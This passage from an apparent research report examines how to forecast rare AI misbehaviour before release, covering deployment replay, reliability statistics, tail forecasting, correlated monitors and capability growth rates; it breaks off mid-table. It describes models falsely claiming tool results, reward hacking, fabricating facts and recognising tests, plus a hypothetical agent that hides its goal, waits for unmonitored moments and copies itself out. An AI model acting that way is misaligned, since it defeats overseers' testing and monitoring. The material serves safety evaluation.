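Williams and colleagues go further by starting from real use. Their method, Deployment Simulation, replays old conversations with a new model. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Choose a user message in each and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
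4. Fix the instructions for the automated graders, then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

This largely solves the weighting problem. If 3% of users ask for medical advice, roughly 3% of the replayed conversations will be about medicine, so nobody has to estimate the share. The developer will also find out within weeks whether the forecast was wrong.

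The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three other versions of GPT-5. The users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying information. The researchers also left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

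For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine included inventing facts, falsely claiming to have finished a task, and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

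Replaying conversations also made the test much harder to recognise. The researchers had GPT-5.2 label transcripts of its own behaviour as real use or tests, and separately searched its reasoning for remarks about alignment tests.

| Source of transcripts | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% |
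| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% |

The ordinary tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions. When GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Similar rates in real and simulated use are reassuring, but they don't rule out differences that GPT-5.2 missed. A replayed conversation contains earlier replies by another model, and a more capable system might notice that it did not write them.

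### How accurate were the forecasts?

Developers first want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, Deployment Simulation, with OpenAI's hard-prompt tests on nine content categories over three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 cases, and the hard-prompt tests did so in 7.

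Part of the difference comes from one category, extremism, which accounts for three of the hard prompts' six misses. Every model scored 0% on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven, a smaller lead than 12 to 7. The hard prompts are still a poor test for extremism, because they couldn't detect a change there. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got eight right and the hard prompts nine.

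The forecast rates were usually fairly close to the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour's actual rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

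That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. Some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others, and they tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

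The researchers had included this "same rate as last time" forecast as a baseline, and they registered in advance the prediction that the simulation would beat it. They scored each forecast by

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

where N is the number of real replies, K is the number that the graders flagged, and p is the forecast rate. The loss is larger when the forecast made the actual count less likely. The simulation had a lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, and the test of its advantage gave p = 0.66. If neither method were better, a result at least as favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three.

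The table below shows some of the successes and failures for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

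The simulation gave warning before release that false claims about tools were about to triple, which is what a developer would hope to get from the method. For calculator hacking, it predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, leaving the forecast 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The simulation also predicted a change in the wrong direction for fabricated facts, and the resulting loss in accuracy almost exactly cancelled the gain from false claims about tools.

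Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better when rates changed a lot. It beat the baseline, which assumes the same rate as last time, in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But this comparison favours the simulation, because the baseline is by definition badly wrong where rates change a lot. A developer deciding whether to release a model does not yet know which categories will change that much.

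The researchers registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The study's main results use the second set. Only the March forecasts could have informed a release decision, and they showed no statistically significant advantage over either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or the hard prompts (p = 0.13).

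The second set initially did much better than the hard prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in how they had converted hard-prompt scores into rates, and correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047. They say this result should not count as confirmation. They also corrected a copying error that had made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was. Reporting these corrections makes the study more credible, but the evidence for the method is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

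### Where did the errors come from?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently. To separate the two causes, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its users' conversations with the same model. The model and the users were the same as in real use, so any difference from the real rate of misbehavior must come from the simulation or from chance. The original replay used conversations from GPT-5.2, so comparing the two replays shows the effect of changed use.

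Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies in real use. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives a rate of 10, and replaying the older model's conversations gives 20. The simulation makes the rate four times too low, and using the older conversations doubles it. The errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 20 is too low by only a factor of two.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. A perfectly faithful simulation would have reduced the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live product, and they have since changed this. If they are right, forecasts for the next few releases should be considerably better.

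Changes in how people use a model may be harder to correct for. A single model's misbehaviour rate often varied more from week to week than the rates of successive models differed from each other. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions after release. Whatever the cause, a risk model that uses one fixed rate for a whole year omits a source of error. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

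A faithful simulation is hardest to build for agents, because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other programs. To avoid giving an unreleased agent access to live systems, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had only basic information, another model trying to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the imitating model also had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. If the two were indistinguishable, the rate would be 50%. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in these simulations and in its real sessions. This shows that the simulation can be faithful for a model already in use, but forecasting how a new agent will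 behave is harder.

### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

Only the developer has its users' conversations, so the researchers tried a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They replayed 100,000 of these with three versions of GPT-5. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

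Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates. That is good for data two or three years out of date, but the forecasts were imprecise, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected to agents, such as false claims about tools or background work. Most WildChat conversations are short, and two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages.

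They also used WildChat to rank 11 models from four companies, and compared the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two were almost identical, so ordinary chats might reveal something about dangerous tendencies. Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that Petri's overall score may depend heavily on common faults, such as giving in to users too easily. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about rare, severe behaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model acting as judge may favour other OpenAI models.

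### How much of this applies to catastrophic risk?

Deployment Simulation works best for behaviour that is common, recognisable in a single reply, and likely to arise in the kinds of conversation people already have. It works less well for attempts by AI agents to escape, which are rare, not recognisable in a single reply, and unlikely to arise in those conversations.

OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If the invented company's agent does a million jobs a year, a 2% yearly chance of an escape attempt is about one attempt in 50 million jobs, which is 250 times rarer than that limit. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, but this only helps if the old conversations include situations in which the behaviour could occur. Those situations may be missing because people give a more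 capable agent more access and longer jobs. For example, the agent's predecessor might never have had the credentials needed to copy itself.

The graders also often rely on the model's written reasoning to tell deception from an honest mistake, so a model that conceals its intentions could get past them. Checking the forecast after release would not reveal the problem, because the same graders count the cases both times. If they catch one in ten cases of a hidden behaviour, they might find 2 per 100,000 in both the simulation and real use, and the forecast would look accurate even though the true rate was 20 per 100,000.

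OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, with its own graders and with data that outsiders can't see, and it has an interest in showing that it can predict how its products will behave. The registered forecasts and the published failures are good reasons to trust the figures, but they don't replace having another developer, or an auditor with access to the private data, repeat the study.

The method could still improve a catastrophic risk model's estimate of an agent's propensity to misbehave. Some behaviours that might precede a loss of control, such as using credentials the agent was not given or disabling a check that slows it down, may be common enough to count. By replaying past jobs, a developer could find out before release whether a new agent does these things more often than the old one. The measured rate would be a much better basis for estimating propensity than a rate from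 an invented scenario. It would still be only a proxy for the chance of an escape attempt, because someone would have to judge how often small violations lead to large ones.

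## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

Suppose the invented company tests its agent on 100,000 jobs and sees no escape attempt. The assumed rate of one attempt in 50 million jobs would almost always give this result, but a rate a hundred times higher would also give it about 80% of the time.

How much a clean test rules out is a matter of arithmetic. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

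(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
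| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

To show that its agent attempts an escape less than once in 50 million jobs, the company would need 150 million trials without an attempt, which would take 150 years at a million jobs a year.

The bound means that any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower, because that also depends on how likely the various rates were before the test. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n instead of 3/n. A single failure in the n trials raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

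### The same limit in aircraft and reactors

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

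Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test flight software that should fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by assuming an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give even odds that the software will run for another t hours without one. Even odds on a billion more failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours first. A much shorter test is enough only for someone who already has strong reasons to trust the software.

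Finding and fixing faults helps, but with diminishing returns. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing five faults cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard once programmers had removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the rest may hardly ever cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

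A repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking, the count of clean trials should restart after each repair. This especially matters for language models, because developers usually repair them with further training, which can change their behaviour in unrelated areas.

Engineers therefore also rely on other evidence. They keep critical designs simple, change trusted designs in small steps, and use mathematical proofs to check that a program meets its specification. They also look at how often the development method has worked before, although a short record supports only modest claims. If a method has succeeded in all n previous uses, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes.

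Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even all this evidence combined could not confirm that software met the highest reliability requirements. Civil aviation regulators responded with guidance that set no numerical limit on software errors and called for good engineering practice instead. Under British nuclear guidelines, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

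Much of this is hard to apply to AI. A large language model is not a simple design, a new version may change all of its weights at once, and nobody has specified misbehaviour formally and completely enough to prove that a model avoids it. Separate safety mechanisms are easier to apply. A company can build a monitor that stops an agent, though the monitor is less useful if it tends to fail at the same moments as the agent.

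AI developers have the advantage of being able to run a model many times in parallel. Deployed language models already answer billions of queries a day, so 3 billion trials would be expensive but not physically impossible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted a similar change in conventional software, where cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The uncertainty is then about whether the test equipment works properly and whether each result is judged correctly.

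In a test of a language model, an automated grader usually classifies each response as safe or a failure. If it catches only one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean trials is about 30/n. If it wrongly flags one safe response in a million, 3 billion trials will produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to check.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three counts each trial only as a pass or a fail, but a language model can provide more information. It normally chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets nine safe answers might get a harmful one on the tenth attempt or the ten-thousandth. Jones, Tong and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the bad output the query's elicitation probability (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). Even when every answer in a test was safe, these probabilities can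 show that some queries were much more likely to fail than others.

Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. Their method measures the elicitation probability p of every query in a test set and converts it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. The researchers then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high:

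log(share of queries scoring ψ or more) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Among n queries, the worst one should be roughly at the level that a share of 1/n reaches. Putting 1/n into the equation gives the forecast score of the worst query:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the worst score by the same amount. The last step converts the score Q back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

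Here is an invented example in which the first two rows come from a test and the other three from the line.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces the bad output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no bad output. But the forecast is that a million queries would probably include one with about a 7% chance of producing a bad output.

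The straight line is an assumption. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, the largest of many random values tends to follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which produces a straight line at the extreme end. They give some reasons to expect it in language models, but their main support for it is that it often fitted their data.

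### How accurate are these forecasts?

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most tests, they used the probability that the model would output one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers.

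The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the share rose to 86%. But the average error over all the tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands to produce that average. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, where even a large factor makes little practical difference.

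A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of more than 200 on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates in a release decision, and this method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the top ten.

The researchers also tried a more realistic version on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and checking them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In some cases no test query produced such instructions more than half the time, but a query in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75% of those cases.

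The experiment closest to loss of control used 100,000 different standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each setting it up as an assistant in a field such as sales or medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no instruction in the test set had pushed that probability above 50%, the average error was 14 points. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

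The method can estimate rarer failures than the rule of three allows because it assumes a shape for the tail, which the researchers checked over at most about three orders of magnitude. They think the line would extend to billions of queries, but they lacked the resources to test this. The forecast also depends on only ten queries, so a different test set can give a quite different line.

### Measuring the risk of a single query

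Measuring the probability that a model writes one particular harmful sentence misses every other way of giving the same information. Sampling answers avoids this problem but requires a very large number of samples when harmful answers are rare. If 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, a tester who samples 500 has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activity, for example by weakening a signal associated with refusing requests. They sample answers from this version, and correct for the fact that it gives harmful answers too often:

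estimated risk = average of [P(answer, original model) / P(answer, unsafe model) × h]

Here h is 1 if a grader judges the answer harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time and the original does so once in 10,000 answers. If all the harmful answers have the same ratio, each counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. With 250 harmful answers in 500 samples, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original's true rate.

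The unsafe version needs to differ enough from the original that harmful answers are no longer rare, but not so much that a few answers with very large ratios could dominate the average. Angell and colleagues therefore search for a version that gives stable estimates, partly by mixing the two models' word probabilities or switching back to the original model partway through an answer.

One study tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

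Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. That comparison can only confirm probabilities large enough to measure with 10,000 samples, so it cannot confirm an estimate of 5 in a trillion, which the paper also reports.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. The experiments covered single replies from models that do not reason before answering, although Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to reasoning and longer conversations. Testers also have to know which behaviour to push the model towards. They can weaken refusals or encourage flattery because they have examples of both, but they may have no examples of the behaviour that would lead to a loss of control.

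### Do future queries resemble the tested ones?

All these calculations assume that the test queries are a fair sample of those the model will receive in use. Suppose the 100,000 clean trials left out a kind of job in which the agent fails 1% of the time. If 1% of future jobs are of this kind, the agent will fail 100,000 times in a billion uses, more than three times the upper bound from the rule of three.

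A model's safe response to one wording of a request is weak evidence that it will respond safely to another, even when the difference is small. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

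Testing many wordings helps. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. They used the formula

P(worst of n queries has a risk above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

where F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of τ or less. But they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request probably ended up in both groups, which makes prediction easier. And if no test query has a risk above τ, the measured F(τ) is 1 and the formula predicts no danger however large n is. Someone then has to fall back on the rule of three or extrapolate the tail, as Jones and colleagues do.

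Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kinds of queries a model receives. They hope that past use will often be representative, but warn that attackers may adapt to a new model and that users may find new applications for it. Deployment Simulation has the same limitation, because it replays past conversations.

### Do copies of a model fail independently?

Safety engineers often use several components so that one can fail without causing an accident. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on every output and each make an error on one input in a million. If their errors are independent, two of them will be wrong together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

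Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together much more often than this assumption predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program makes a failure by another more likely, even if the teams that wrote them never spoke.

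Copies of one AI model should be much less independent than that, because they have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. If a company uses a second copy of its agent to monitor the first, and each overlooks 1% of dangerous actions, the pair will overlook 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent and 1 in 100 if they are identical. A different model would probably be a better monitor, but the Knight and Leveson result is a reason to measure how often both models fail together instead of multiplying their failure rates.

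Dependence between trials also weakens the test. A developer could reach 100,000 trials by running 1,000 prompts 100 times each. If failure depends entirely on the prompt, this is equivalent to 1,000 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 100,000. Real models fall between these extremes, but the effect of rewording suggests that the prompt matters a lot.

Rare joint failures are hard to rule out by testing. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Someone who then assumed the programs fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

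### What if the model picks its moment?

Unlike an ordinary software fault, an agent with a hidden goal might choose when to cause a failure, waiting until an attempt is likely to succeed. Suppose the company's agent always tries to copy itself out when it has the necessary credentials and the monitoring is down, and never tries otherwise.

| How often the opportunity arises | Chance that 100,000 test jobs are clean | Attempts the 95% bound allows in a billion jobs | Actual attempts in a billion jobs |
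|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million jobs, in tests and in use | 99% | 30,000 | 100 |
| Never in tests, once in 10,000 jobs in use | 100% | 30,000 | 100,000 |

In the first row, the bound is correct but misleading, because the agent makes all 100 attempts when nobody is watching. If it made them at random moments, most would happen while the monitoring was working, and the company could stop it after the first few.

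The bound in the second row is wrong because the company tested the agent in a sealed environment without real credentials, where the opportunity could not arise. Running more tests in that environment, however many, would tighten the bound without making it more accurate.

Extrapolating from near misses would not help either. The agent's elicitation probability is zero on every job without the opportunity and 100% on every job with it, so evaluators could not predict the jump from the ten highest test scores. Importance sampling would correctly estimate a risk of zero for each tested job. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in conventional software, which can work perfectly until one specific combination of events occurs.

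A better approach is for the company to stage opportunities. If the agent takes none of 300 realistic staged opportunities, then by the rule of three, the chance that it takes any given one is at most 1%. If a billion jobs contain 100 real opportunities, as in the first row, that means an average of at most one attempt. Ordinary testing would need 3 billion jobs without an attempt to give the same bound.

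This works only if the testers think of the right kind of opportunity and the agent cannot tell that they staged it. If it recognises 270 of the 300 as fake and behaves well because of that, only 30 trials count and the bound rises to about 10%. If it recognises all of them, the result provides no bound.

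## Can the rate of capability gain be measured and projected?

A test result applies only to the model that the company tested. If the company replaces that model before the next test, the old result can be badly out of date, so a risk model needs the rate at which capability grows as well as its present level. For the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, growth between two tests is

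factor = 2^(time between tests / doubling time)

If the time horizon doubles every four months and the company tests every six, its agent's time horizon could grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests.

The risk does not have to rise by the same factor. Suppose copying itself out is one long task for the agent, and the odds of success double whenever the time horizon does. After six months, a 50% chance of success would rise by about half, to 74%, while a 1% chance would nearly triple, to 2.8%. The growth rate therefore matters most for abilities that models barely have, which are also the ones where today's test results look most reassuring.

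The rate also determines how long defenders have to prepare. Suppose the company thinks its agent will become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, and the current version is at 10. Reaching 40 hours takes two doublings, or eight months at a doubling time of four months. At the slowest and fastest doubling times that METR has published, it would take about 13 months or just under six. If better monitoring takes a year to build, only the slowest rate leaves enough time.

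### Fitting a line to the time horizon

METR plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂(time horizon) = a + (release date) / D

D is the doubling time, and a straight line here means exponential growth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear one or a hyperbolic one, in which growth keeps speeding up. But that comparison used models released up to March 2025, so it leaves out most of the period in which growth may have sped up.

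The slope of the trend depends heavily on where the line starts. The first two columns below come from the table METR (2026) published in January, and the others are calculated from them. The last column gives the date at which the trend would reach a time horizon of 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes.

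| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year | 160 hours by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9× | 3.6× | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.6× | 6.9× | August 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1× | 17× | February 2027 |

Fitting a trend over a shorter window tracks recent progress more closely but leaves fewer models to average out noise. METR's January series includes only 11 models since 2023 that were state of the art. METR reports a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time of the trend starting in 2023, but no interval for the trend starting in 2024.

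The measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's older task set and 131 days with the newer one. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The models were mostly the same, so the difference in doubling time came mainly from the change in how METR measured them.

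### Which errors change the rate?

An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time can be more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to faster workers, which would make the error grow with task length and change the slope.

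The error METR corrected in March 2026 was of this second kind. Its software had penalised steep curves when fitting success rates against task length, which made the curves too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task. According to METR (2026), fixing the error lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The January table predates the fix, so its doubling times are probably a little too short.

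The doubling time is underestimated more when the models being compared were released closer together. Suppose two models were released 600 days apart, with a doubling time of 89 days between them. Lowering only the later model's time horizon by 20% lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days. If the models were released only 100 days apart, the same correction would lengthen it to 125 days. A new trend estimated from only the latest two models is therefore much more sensitive to such errors than one estimated from several years of data.

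Random error also makes growth hard to measure over short windows. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier, had an estimate of 5.3 hours. Even if that estimate were exact, growth between the two models could have been anything from none to twelvefold.

The treatment of cheating can change the estimated rate even more. METR's reviewers check runs for reward hacking, and when they find it, they could count the run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says cheating kept METR from getting a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's three values for the model range from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours. Measured from Opus 4.5, about seven months earlier, they imply doubling times of about 200 days, 57 days and less than 40 days.

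The success threshold has a large effect on the level. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and only a little over an hour at 80%. It may have much less effect on the rate. In METR's model, the time horizon at success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. If b is the same for every model, the 80% figure is a fixed fraction of the 50% figure, and both double equally fast. METR found that a shared b predicted results on unseen tasks better than the alternatives it tried, and the two published trends are indeed very similar.

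Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, so part of the rapid growth since 2024 falls in this easier range. Time horizons then grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR's first paper (METR, 2026), which is a doubling every three and a half months. They were already near an hour when that period began, so the easier range can't explain all of the growth.

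### Do other measures show the same growth?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% time horizon at a similar 4.2 months.

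These are not independent confirmations, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had already measured, and the institute was analysing METR's series. The institute's cyber tests are a better check because they use different tasks. In the same month, the institute reported that new models were above its earlier cyber trend, so at least in that field, a line fitted to older models gave a forecast that was too low.

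Models that a company has not released may be improving faster. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, examining the company's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The new rate is about 29 points a year. If the five-point rule applies to this index, the time horizon would double roughly every two months, and the company that tests every six months would see it grow 7.5-fold between tests instead of 2.8-fold.

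That slope depends on which models are included. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the factor of 1.7 Anthropic had reported earlier because METR's includes unreleased models. It also reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. dprkay redrew the chart in a forum comment, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matched the data well. The distinction between a jump and a lasting change of slope matters for a risk model because only a lasting change keeps shortening the time defenders have.

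Outsiders can do little to settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report's interval for the underlying pace of improvement, 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, would represent the uncertainty in a risk model better than the single figure of 1.9. However, a company estimating the risk from internal deployment needs the slope for its own unreleased models, which it can calculate.

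### Does the benchmark rate apply to real work?

METR chose tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can grade. Real work has neither, so the growth rate there may differ. The November 2026 update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

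Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups, one can fit METR's curve through these figures.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
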